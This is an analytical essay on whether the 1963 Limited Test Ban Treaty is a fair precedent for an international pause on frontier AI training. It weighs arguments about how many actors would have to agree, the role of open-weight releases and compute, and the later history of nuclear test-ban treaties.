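# The number of actors and open-weight releases in comparisons of an AI pause with the 1963 test ban

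## The argument from many actors and the reply from few

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it.

Since 2023, people who want to halt development of the most capable AI systems have cited nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals can jointly stop doing something dangerous. Critics object that the nuclear agreements required only a few governments to agree, while dozens of companies in many countries develop AI and anyone can download powerful models. Defenders answer that very few of those companies could build the most capable systems, and that only those few, or their governments, would have to agree.

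### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers train it by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model does well on a vast body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. After the main training, developers usually do post-training, which is further training that changes the model's abilities or behaviour and can take far less compute.

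Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and modify. Capability also spreads through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Diffusion is the spread of capability from the leaders to everyone else, whether through published weights, distillation, published research or staff who change jobs.

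A pause is an agreed stop to training models beyond some limit. For instance, governments might forbid any training run above a fixed number of FLOP until a certain date. Pacing is an agreed limit on how fast capabilities advance. Governments might, for example, let the maximum FLOP for a training run rise by a set proportion each year.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) just after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its latest language model. The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and "include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

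The institute did not list the key actors. It also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) noted in reporting on the letter. It quoted an earlier remark by OpenAI that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. The institute replied that this point had come, but it asked for a full stop rather than the pacing OpenAI had described.

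Bill Gates made the best-known early objection about the number of actors. He wasn't a disinterested party, since he had co-founded Microsoft, which put a further $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023. Pringle (2023), in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, reported that Gates told Reuters he saw little use in asking "one particular group" to pause. Gates also said he did not understand "who they're saying could stop", or whether every country in the world would agree to stop. He raised these points as questions and did not say how many actors there were.

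The institute had published an answer a few days before in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". It proposed using training compute as a proxy for how powerful a model is, so that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short.

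Gates and the institute were partly addressing different questions. He asked which countries would have to consent, and the institute answered with the number of labs that could train a model larger than GPT-4. Its answer about catching up also covers only the six-month pause it had asked for.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter within a year, but no leading company paused. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, written for the institute on the letter's anniversary, observed that the companies had if anything sped up. Their failure to pause is weak evidence that there were too many actors, because even the small pool of labs did not stop. In its 2023 answers, the institute attributed this to competitive pressure among the labs, which can arise between just two companies.

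### Who has compared AI with nuclear arms control

The institute did not cite the test ban as a precedent. In the letter it named human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. In the answers it pointed to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on limits to research with recombinant DNA. The test ban came up elsewhere in the 2023 debate in a point about duration, as an example of a temporary moratorium that became permanent law.

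A few writers who see nuclear arms control as a useful guide mention test bans specifically. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, included the 1963 treaty in a study of how states check compliance. Aaron Scher, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, listed US–Soviet agreements to stop certain kinds of testing among the precedents for an AI treaty, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), recalled that Washington had moved from the brink of nuclear war to arms limits and test bans, and argued for a similar détente over AI. He came closer to the question of numbers, describing one race between "around five" companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen) and another between two superpowers.

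Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the critical case most clearly in *AI and the A-bomb*. They wrote that AI development, unlike nuclear weapons, is "diffuse, spanning tens of firms and countries", which makes its spread much harder to limit. But they were comparing AI with nuclear weapons in general. They chose the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Outer Space Treaty as models to copy, and both restrict how states behave but leave them free to develop the underlying technology.

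Many writers make the point about numbers, but few on either side compare the 1963 treaty's three original signatories with the number of AI developers and argue from the difference. A full statement of the argument therefore has to draw on several writers.

### The argument and the reply as premises

A necessary party is an actor whose refusal to join an agreement would defeat its purpose. A holdout is an actor that is able to do what the agreement forbids and has not joined. Some holdouts are not necessary parties, because the agreement can achieve its purpose without them.

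The argument from many actors then runs:

1. An agreement to stop an activity achieves its purpose only if every necessary party joins.
2. The necessary parties to the 1963 treaty were three governments.
3. The necessary parties to an AI pause are all the companies and states that can train a frontier model, plus everyone who could get as far by building on models that others have released.
4. That group is large, and diffusion keeps enlarging it.
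5. The larger the group, the smaller the chance that all its members agree and then keep their word.
6. Therefore the 1963 treaty gives little reason to think that an AI pause could work.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is a historical claim, and it is less obvious than it looks because France had already tested a bomb and was not one of the three. Premise 5 is plausible as a tendency, but a dozen allies may well agree on something that two enemies cannot.

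Most of the dispute is over premises 3 and 4. Klyman and Piliero supported them by citing the number of notable machine learning models built in 2023, when firms built 51 and governments built two. These figures show that private companies lead the field, which was not true of nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence of how many actors could break a pause, because they count models rather than companies, one company can build several, and a notable model may be far from the frontier.

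Their point about openly released models is stronger. They argued that very little can prevent a model's spread once a developer has released it openly, and that many models just one generation behind the best were already free to download.

The reply from few actors runs:

1. A pause on frontier training restrains only those who could otherwise train a frontier model.
2. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips.
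3. Few companies have that many chips, and those companies answer to even fewer governments.
4. A government can bind the companies on its territory, so governments are the parties that have to agree.
5. Everyone outside the agreement is too far behind to matter while the pause lasts, or the members can keep them behind.
6. Therefore the necessary parties to an AI pause are about as few as the parties that made the 1963 treaty.

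Critics concede much of this. Klyman and Piliero, for example, wrote that few actors had the computing power to build advanced models and that the United States and China together held more than two-thirds of the world's supply. They thought this put the two countries in a position to decide what controls AI should have.

Commentators disagree about whether controlling chips could limit AI as controlling fissile material limits nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, scarce inputs that some states can deny to others, and computing power is only the closest equivalent. Baker thought AI had an advantage because a few suppliers dominate the making of high-end chips, while uranium sources and nuclear facilities are relatively scattered. Both views can be right, because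 those suppliers may control who gets new chips but not the millions already doing lawful work in data centres.

Premise 4 has some support in nuclear-age law. The critics Klyman and Piliero pointed out that the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and they wanted a similar rule for AI. If governments accepted such a rule, a country with ten AI companies would still be one party to an agreement.

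Premise 5 is the weakest. Baker wrote in a footnote that actors outside an agreement would need to be "sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked". The Future of Life Institute could assume that these actors were behind because it was asking for a pause of only six months. Over several years the assumption is much harder to defend, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, expected this trend to continue in CyberScoop's mid-2023 report *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, though he favoured controls on chips as the best tool available. The same report described an early experiment in 2022 in which researchers at the company Together trained a model on assorted chips linked by slow internet connections. If others could do the same with frontier models,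 counting large data centres would miss some of the actors that matter.

Having few parties would not guarantee that they could agree, either. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir considered the pause that defenders of the idea propose, a conditional slowdown that "the handful of actors" at the frontier could verify among themselves. He thought it would fail because neither Washington nor Beijing would stop without proof that the other had. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that he knew of no case of major powers limiting a technology that they considered very important to their security and for which they had no military substitute. Neither objection depends on the number of actors, so someone who holds them would expect a pause to fail even with two parties.

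### Three counts under one word

"Actors" can refer to at least three groups, and people on both sides move between them without notice.

One way to count the actors is to include only frontier trainers, those able to train a frontier model. Ferguson's five or so companies and the institute's very small pool are both counts of this kind.

Another way to count actors is to count the parties whose cooperation a pause would need. This number can be smaller than the number of frontier trainers, because one government may answer for several companies. It can also be larger, because a state that trains no frontier model may still be able to wreck a pause by supplying chips or chip-making equipment to a holdout. CyberScoop reported that the United States relied on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China.

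The number of necessary parties also depends on what an agreement is for, and proposals from 2026 differ widely on it:

- Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, pause development. On the same day the writer Sebastian Mallaby called for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with China and other powers at the table. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which is hostile to both ideas, reported them together. Sanders's list had no Chinese company on it, and no Google.
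- Anthropic, one of the companies on that list, held that a real pause would take several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, all stopping at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).
- Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a "capability pause" by a single lab. The lab would stop its frontier training runs on its own definition and resume if nobody followed. Such a pause needs one party to begin. It still needs others if it is to slow the field down.

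The last count is of downstream users, meaning everyone who can use or build on what others release. For an open-weight model, this is anyone with suitable hardware, and nobody keeps a register of them. Closed models can add to the number if they leak, and Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, told CyberScoop that it takes only one person to leak a model.

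Suppose that five companies in two countries can train frontier models, and one of them publishes its weights. Ten thousand organisations download the files, but there are still only five frontier trainers. A pause might need the agreement of two governments or of many more, depending on what the downloaders can do with the model. If the pause is meant to prevent models more capable than any that exist, a downloader who only runs the published model doesn't undermine it. A downloader who can push the model past the agreed limit by post-training, or use it to train a stronger successor, could.

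If the purpose is to prevent harmful use, everyone who downloads the weights counts as an actor. But a pause on training is poorly suited to that purpose, because it can only hold back the next release. A critic who counts thousands of actors and a defender who counts two may agree on every fact in the example but assume different purposes for the pause.

### A training run as the counterpart of a nuclear test

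Comparing an AI pause with the test ban requires deciding what in AI corresponds to a nuclear explosion. The natural candidate is a large training run. Both are distinct, expensive events that depend on physical inputs few actors control, and a rule can forbid either one without restricting the rest of the field. The Future of Life Institute suggested this kind of rule, based on a compute threshold, and said explicitly that other AI research could continue.

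Monitoring differs between the two cases in ways that affect the count of actors. Baker described how monitors of test bans use remote sensors to pick up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from a test and work out where it took place. Outsiders can therefore watch for tests even by states that never signed a treaty. For AI, he looked to inspections of data centres and to devices built into the chips, such as a log of activity that no one can alter undetected. Inspecting a data centre requires the consent of whoever controls it, so a holdout in AI could be harder to detect as well as harder to persuade.

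A nuclear test gives a government information about a bomb design, and a government that stops testing can still build the designs it already trusts. A training run produces the AI model itself. Members of a pause would therefore give up more than the nuclear powers did under the test ban, so each may be harder to persuade, even if there are only a few of them.

The publication of a model's weights has no obvious counterpart in the 1963 treaty, or in nuclear weapons generally. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quoted two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs* who found "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability so general and improvable. Gibbons herself was concerned that the heads of AI companies can decide on such a release much as an American president can decide alone on a nuclear launch. Klyman and Piliero wrote that other governments can notice reactors,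 fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, whereas a model is a file. They added that fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards easily and cheaply.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to an open-weight release might be a government printing a working bomb design in a newspaper, but readers would still lack the plutonium to build it. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model, far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

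A pause on training, taken literally, would not restrict the release of model weights. A developer that finished a model the day before the pause began could publish the weights the day after without breaking it. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for better ways to track leaked models but did not ask labs to withhold their weights.

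## The 1963 treaty: three governments agreed and two testing powers stayed out

The three governments that agreed to the 1963 treaty had spent nearly five years failing to agree on a wider one, and a fourth country, France, was already testing its own bombs. People who argue that an AI pause would be harder because it involves more actors treat the treaty as the easy case, because only three governments had to agree.

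### The failed talks on a comprehensive ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The tests spread radioactive debris, or fallout, far beyond the test sites. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of its crew.

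In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. That autumn the three governments stopped testing and began negotiating a permanent ban on all tests.

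Underground tests were the obstacle to a comprehensive ban. Seismographs record both earthquakes and underground explosions, and the US government held that its experts could not always tell which was which. It wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. The Soviet government answered that each country's own instruments were enough, and it regarded foreign inspectors as spies. In its paper *Comprehensive Test Ban*, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) later gave this disagreement as the reason a comprehensive treaty was impossible in 1963. The American worry was partly mistaken, since Burr and Montford note that new US data from the period exaggerated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes.

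The halt in testing ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed, and the two superpowers exploded more than 200 devices in 1961 and 1962. Their negotiators kept talking, increasingly about how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. The United States had long asked for about 20. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept two or three, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four. Kennedy wrote back that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean had held these conversations without an interpreter.

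By April 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was offering three. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) carried a joint letter in which Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve". Kennedy was privately willing to accept six or even five. Khrushchev didn't raise his offer, and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

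The figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred of them a year. If inspectors picked at random from a hundred tremors, any one secret test would have a 7 per cent chance of being inspected under the American number of seven visits, and a 3 per cent chance under the Soviet number of three. A government that held ten secret tests in a year would have about a one-in-two chance of at least one being inspected with seven visits, and about one in four with three. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, so their odds of catching a cheat would be better. But neither number marks a point at which cheating stops being worthwhile, which fits the view of Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, that both were political judgements about tolerable uncertainty.

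### The Moscow talks of July 1963

A ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the sea avoided the dispute. The United States had suggested one in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. He then publicly offered such a ban himself in East Berlin. Officials in Washington took a partial ban much more seriously after that, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963).

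Kennedy sent the diplomat W. Averell Harriman to Moscow, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, his science minister. They met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 15 July, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev began by withdrawing even the two or three inspections he had once accepted. When Harriman assured him that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. He said that a three-environment ban involved no inspection and that he was ready to sign one.

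The negotiators worked largely from a draft that the Americans and British had submitted in August 1962. They disagreed over two clauses, one that allowed explosions for peaceful purposes if the signatories agreed to them and one that let a member withdraw if another country's test threatened its security. On 17 July the Americans gave up the clause on peaceful explosions in return for Soviet acceptance of a withdrawal clause. The Soviets also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances but eventually agreed not to make the test ban depend on it.

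The three delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after the first meeting, and their foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It entered into force on 10 October.

### The articles that concern numbers

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and under Water* (1964) contains the full text. It names the three governments as the "Original Parties" and gives them powers that no later member has:

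- Under Article III, the treaty took effect once the three Original Parties had ratified it. It did not have to wait for anyone else.
- The same article opens the treaty to all states, at any time.
- Under Article II, any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can call a conference to consider it. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all three Original Parties, so each of the three has a veto.
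- Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

More than 80 other governments, including West Germany, Japan, India, Israel and Pakistan, signed the London copy of the treaty before it entered into force, although the treaty did not need such a large membership. Critics of an AI pause who speak of "three signatories" are counting only the parties the treaty needed.

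Two provisions deal with states that stay outside. Article I forbids each party to cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's explosions in the three environments, so a party may not help a holdout to test. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (National Security Archive, 2013) cites declassified papers showing that State Department officials feared secret Pentagon programmes to monitor French atmospheric tests might breach the treaty, presumably because of this rule. The withdrawal clause lets a party leave if a holdout's tests make staying in too dangerous, so the three governments could sign without first securing the agreement of every state that might test.

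### France and China

France had been testing since 13 February 1960, so four countries had exploded nuclear weapons by the time the three governments signed. China became the fifth on 16 October 1964, and neither France nor China joined the treaty.

The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) counts 50 French tests in the atmosphere. France had held four of them in Algeria by 1961, and the other 46 ran from 1966 to 1974. All 23 of China's atmospheric tests came after the treaty, the last of them in October 1980. (The *Nuclear Testing Chronology* gives China two fewer tests in all.)

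| | Atmospheric tests, all years | Atmospheric tests after the treaty | Underground tests, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 0 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 496 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| France | 50 | 46 | 160 |
| China | 23 | 23 | 22 |

France and China, which stayed out of the treaty, conducted 69 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, or about four a year. The three parties to the treaty had together averaged 38 a year from 1953 to 1958.

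Measurements of fallout inside China show the same contrast. *Chinese testing at Lop Nur* (Makhijani, 2022) reports that radioactive deposits there reached a large peak in 1962 because of Soviet tests, two years before China had a bomb. China's own tests caused smaller peaks in 1966, 1971, 1973 and 1977. Chinese tests still mattered to people living under their plumes, since those in 1974 and 1980 left heavy deposits of radioactive iodine in the cities of Lanzhou and Xining. But if the treaty's purpose was to cut fallout across the world, it did not need France and China to join.

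The negotiators did not know in advance that France and China would stay out. The Soviet draft treaty mentioned France, and Khrushchev told Harriman and Hailsham that he had to take account of a nuclear power allied to them both. Hailsham replied that he could not see how to get French agreement, and Harriman said it would be embarrassing even to discuss the text without the French in the room. Khrushchev then dropped the reference, saying that French membership was not a precondition, but he reserved the right to return to the question. When Harriman asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa.

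American leaders had talked as if a Chinese test would end the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Japan's foreign minister in December 1962 that a Chinese test would "destroy" a test ban, as Burr and Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Kennedy told Macmillan in June 1963 that the United States would have to resume testing once China had tested. But when China tested 14 months after the signing, none of the three governments used the withdrawal clause or resumed atmospheric tests.

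The treaty could survive without France and China partly because they were so far behind. The three parties had carried out 455 atmospheric tests before they stopped, while France had carried out four and China none. Khrushchev told his visitors that both sides had already done enough tests and hardly needed to continue. France and China were just beginning their programmes and would have given up far more under the same ban. An AI pause would plausibly divide states in a similar way, with the leaders more willing to stop than those still catching up.

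### How far the treaty slowed the spread of weapons

Kennedy was more concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons than about fallout. He told his National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that the primary purpose of the negotiations was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, and he thought a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful". In March he told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Council on Foreign Relations, *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*, 2026).

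American officials expected world opinion to turn against China if it tested in defiance of the treaty. They also hoped that an agreement with Moscow would allow joint pressure on China, perhaps even joint military action. In a thesis, Wang (2020) interprets the whole American pursuit of the test ban as an attempt to use the Sino-Soviet quarrel to stifle China's nuclear programme.

Kennedy instructed Harriman to ask whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. According to Burr and Richelson, he also could not agree to isolate Peking while France, an American ally, was refusing to sign the treaty.

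Khrushchev seems to have been happy, however, for China to be isolated through the treaty. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman theorized on 18 July that Khrushchev wanted as many members as possible so that China would be alone in staying out. The foreign editor of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, had just told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join, so that poorer nations, especially in Africa, would press China to follow. Dozens of those countries signed within weeks, but China still went on to test a nuclear weapon.

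Harriman also told Khrushchev that Washington believed no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted this, because a newcomer could test underground at greater expense, but they thought the ban "worth a try". The doubters were right. India signed the treaty in 1963, ratified it the day it entered into force, and exploded its first device in 1974 without breaking the treaty, because the test was underground. Pakistan, another signatory, tested underground in 1998.

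Only six countries had tested by 1975, far fewer than the fifteen or twenty nuclear powers Kennedy feared. It is hard to say how much the test ban contributed, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the superpowers' protection of their allies also discouraged new weapons programmes. The treaty failed in the case that mattered most to Kennedy. It was meant to prevent a Chinese bomb, which required China to join, and China did not. The treaty therefore needed three parties for one of its purposes and at least four for another.

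### What Britain added

Britain had conducted 21 of the three parties' 455 atmospheric tests, and the dispute over inspections was mainly between Washington and Moscow. When the two superpowers began private talks in January 1963, Macmillan had to ask Kennedy to include Britain. The Soviets formally accepted British participation only after the fourth meeting, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on those talks. Before the July mission, Hailsham acknowledged to the Americans that he had been instructed to accept whatever three-environment ban they and the Soviets agreed on, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Article III made Britain's signature legally necessary, but by then it was hardly in doubt.

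Britain mattered more in the years before. In 1962 Kennedy wanted to use British-controlled Christmas Island for a new series of atmospheric tests. Macmillan agreed but wanted any announcement of the tests to come with a new disarmament initiative. Britain also proposed a plan in Geneva with fewer inspections than the American one, and Macmillan co-signed the letter of April 1963 that offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. It is fair to call the final bargain a two-power deal in which a close ally of one side pushed for compromise. That helps defenders of an AI pause a little, since they also propose to build on an agreement between two powers. But it makes the treaty weaker evidence than it first appears for the claim that even three independent governments can agree.

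### Why the limited ban succeeded

The same three governments failed to agree on a comprehensive test ban, then concluded a limited one that had been proposed years earlier. Because the number of parties did not change, their small number cannot by itself explain why they agreed on the limited ban but not the comprehensive one, or why they agreed when they did.

Having few parties did make bargaining easier. In early 1963 the Soviet side broke off private talks and moved the discussion to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. American officials thought it hoped other members would press Washington to give way. That move achieved nothing, but when three delegations met by themselves in Moscow, they reached agreement within ten days. The small number of parties also made it easier to overlook breaches. Article I forbids underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border,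 and both superpowers' underground tests sometimes did so. The National Security Archive describes a "gentlemen's agreement" between the two not to criticize each other publicly.

Detection explains much better where the negotiators drew the line. They banned the tests that each side could monitor from its own territory and permitted those that the United States believed required inspectors. Monitoring from afar was still imperfect. France's official total, published in 1985, was 138 tests, 11 more than outsiders had thought, according to NRDC, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals. Detection also doesn't explain why agreement took another five years after the 1958 experts judged atmospheric tests easy to detect.

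Public fear of fallout gave both leaders a reason to stop atmospheric tests in particular. In 1954 it had led Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, to complain that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks". But fear was widespread throughout the 1950s and did not prevent the enormous test series of 1961 and 1962. The political situation changed in the months before the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, Kennedy's conciliatory speech in June 1963 pleased Khrushchev, and the Soviet quarrel with China was becoming an open break.

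The treaty still allowed underground testing, which gave the armed forces a substitute for the tests it banned. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that American superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments". If they had opposed the treaty in Senate hearings, it would probably have failed. They accepted it on conditions that included continued testing, and in August, before the Senate had voted, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests. The three parties held 1,335 underground tests in all, most of them after 1963. The Soviet Union tested until 1990, Britain until 1991 and the United States until 1992. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

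Robert Trager, who had made the point about military substitutes to CyberScoop, later worked with two colleagues to look for cases in which major powers had accepted verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. They found no clear case (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). The powers that banned biological weapons in 1972 had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricted deployments that few planners thought effective. The United States accepted limits on missile defences in 1972, when the technology worked poorly, and withdrew once the technology looked more promising. Emery-Xu and colleagues' explanation is that small states can give up weapons and rely on a great power's protection, while a great power has no comparable protector.

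The test ban fits their pattern, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they would have preferred to ban underground tests as well, but they could not agree on inspection. Underground tests were both the hardest to verify and the ones the armed forces most wanted to keep, so the 1963 treaty can't show which of the two mattered more. The comprehensive ban of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, is a harder case for the theory. Second, the rule is somewhat loose, because after any successful agreement a sceptic can usually find something the parties kept and call it a substitute. When the Joint Chiefs were arguing against the ban, they did not regard underground testing as a full replacement.

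The 1963 treaty allowed underground testing, which made it acceptable to the American military but also let weapons development continue. An AI pause might leave its members a similar substitute. Developers could keep improving finished models by post-training, and governments could put those models to wider military use. A good substitute would make a pause easier to accept but less effective. Continued development was tolerable in a treaty that mainly reduced fallout, but a pause meant to stop capabilities from advancing could not allow as much.

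## Later nuclear treaties that needed many members

Two later nuclear treaties involved far more governments than the 1963 one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits who may have nuclear weapons, has about 190 members and has been in force since 1970. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, has 179 ratifications but has never entered into force. Their negotiators chose very different rules for when each treaty would take effect.

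### How 44 states came to hold a veto

In November 1993 the UN General Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus, to write a comprehensive test ban. For two years the diplomats paid little attention to the rule for entry into force and assumed they could easily settle it at the end, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the talks by the disarmament institute ACRONYM.

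Many negotiators, including India's, favoured requiring a simple number of ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention had done with any 65. The United States suggested 40 states plus the five declared nuclear powers. Russia, China, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt wanted the treaty to take effect only once it had been ratified by all eight countries they assumed could test a bomb: the five declared powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan.

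Britain suggested a formula that covered only those eight countries, but India, China and Israel objected to being singled out. Britain then proposed a list of 37 countries that would host important parts of the monitoring network, and India responded by withdrawing its facilities from the network. In June 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a compromise: if the listed countries had not all ratified after five years, 75 ratifications from any countries could bring the treaty into force among those that had joined. France, the United States and most other delegations wanted some flexibility so that no listed country could block the treaty. But Russia and Britain rejected Ramaker's version outright, and he gave in.

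The final list has 44 states. *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website, explains how the negotiators arrived at it. A state is on the list if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The date matters because the conference had agreed only the day before to admit new members, including Israel. The formula therefore covered all eight countries without naming them as a group, along with 36 others, including Bangladesh and Peru.

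Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of the 44 states has ratified it. If one of them never ratifies, the treaty never enters into force, even if every other country has joined. The states that have ratified can hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they can't waive the requirement. Some delegates dismissed the idea in advance as a "handwringing conference". The Arms Control Association counts fourteen such meetings since 1999 and calls them pro forma.

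India blocked consensus on the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva. South Asian Voices' *CTBT at 20* quotes its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, as saying India would not sign "this unequal treaty, not now, nor later". India argued that nobody could make a treaty's entry into force depend on a country that had refused to join. It also objected on security grounds, because it would give up testing while China kept an arsenal it had already tested. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. This got around India's veto, but India remained one of the 44 countries that had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force.

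### The nine missing ratifications

Of the 44 listed states, 35 have ratified. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to the *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) of the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT. In July 2026, Tonga, which is not among the 44, became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, an announcement by the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network.

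The rule gives a veto even to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Egypt and Iran. Other such countries took years to ratify, including Colombia, which did so in 2008, and Indonesia, which did so in 2012. In 1996 Bangladesh told the conference that its decision would depend on "budgetary arithmetic", since it was one of the poorest countries in the world. It ratified in 2000.

The United States signed on the first day, but in October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, though it remains a signatory. Its withdrawal raised the number of required states that had not ratified from eight to nine. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal, twice as long as under the 1963 treaty, and state its reasons.

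### Testing since 1998

Countries have almost stopped testing nuclear weapons anyway. The five recognised nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. India and Pakistan each held a short series in May 1998. Since then only North Korea has tested, and it did so six times between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty has helped to discourage testing. International law obliges states that have signed the treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, and in 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that any nuclear test would defeat that purpose. The treaty's monitoring network is also running, with 307 certified facilities, and it detected the North Korean tests. But India and Pakistan never signed, and they have refrained from testing under voluntary moratoria instead.

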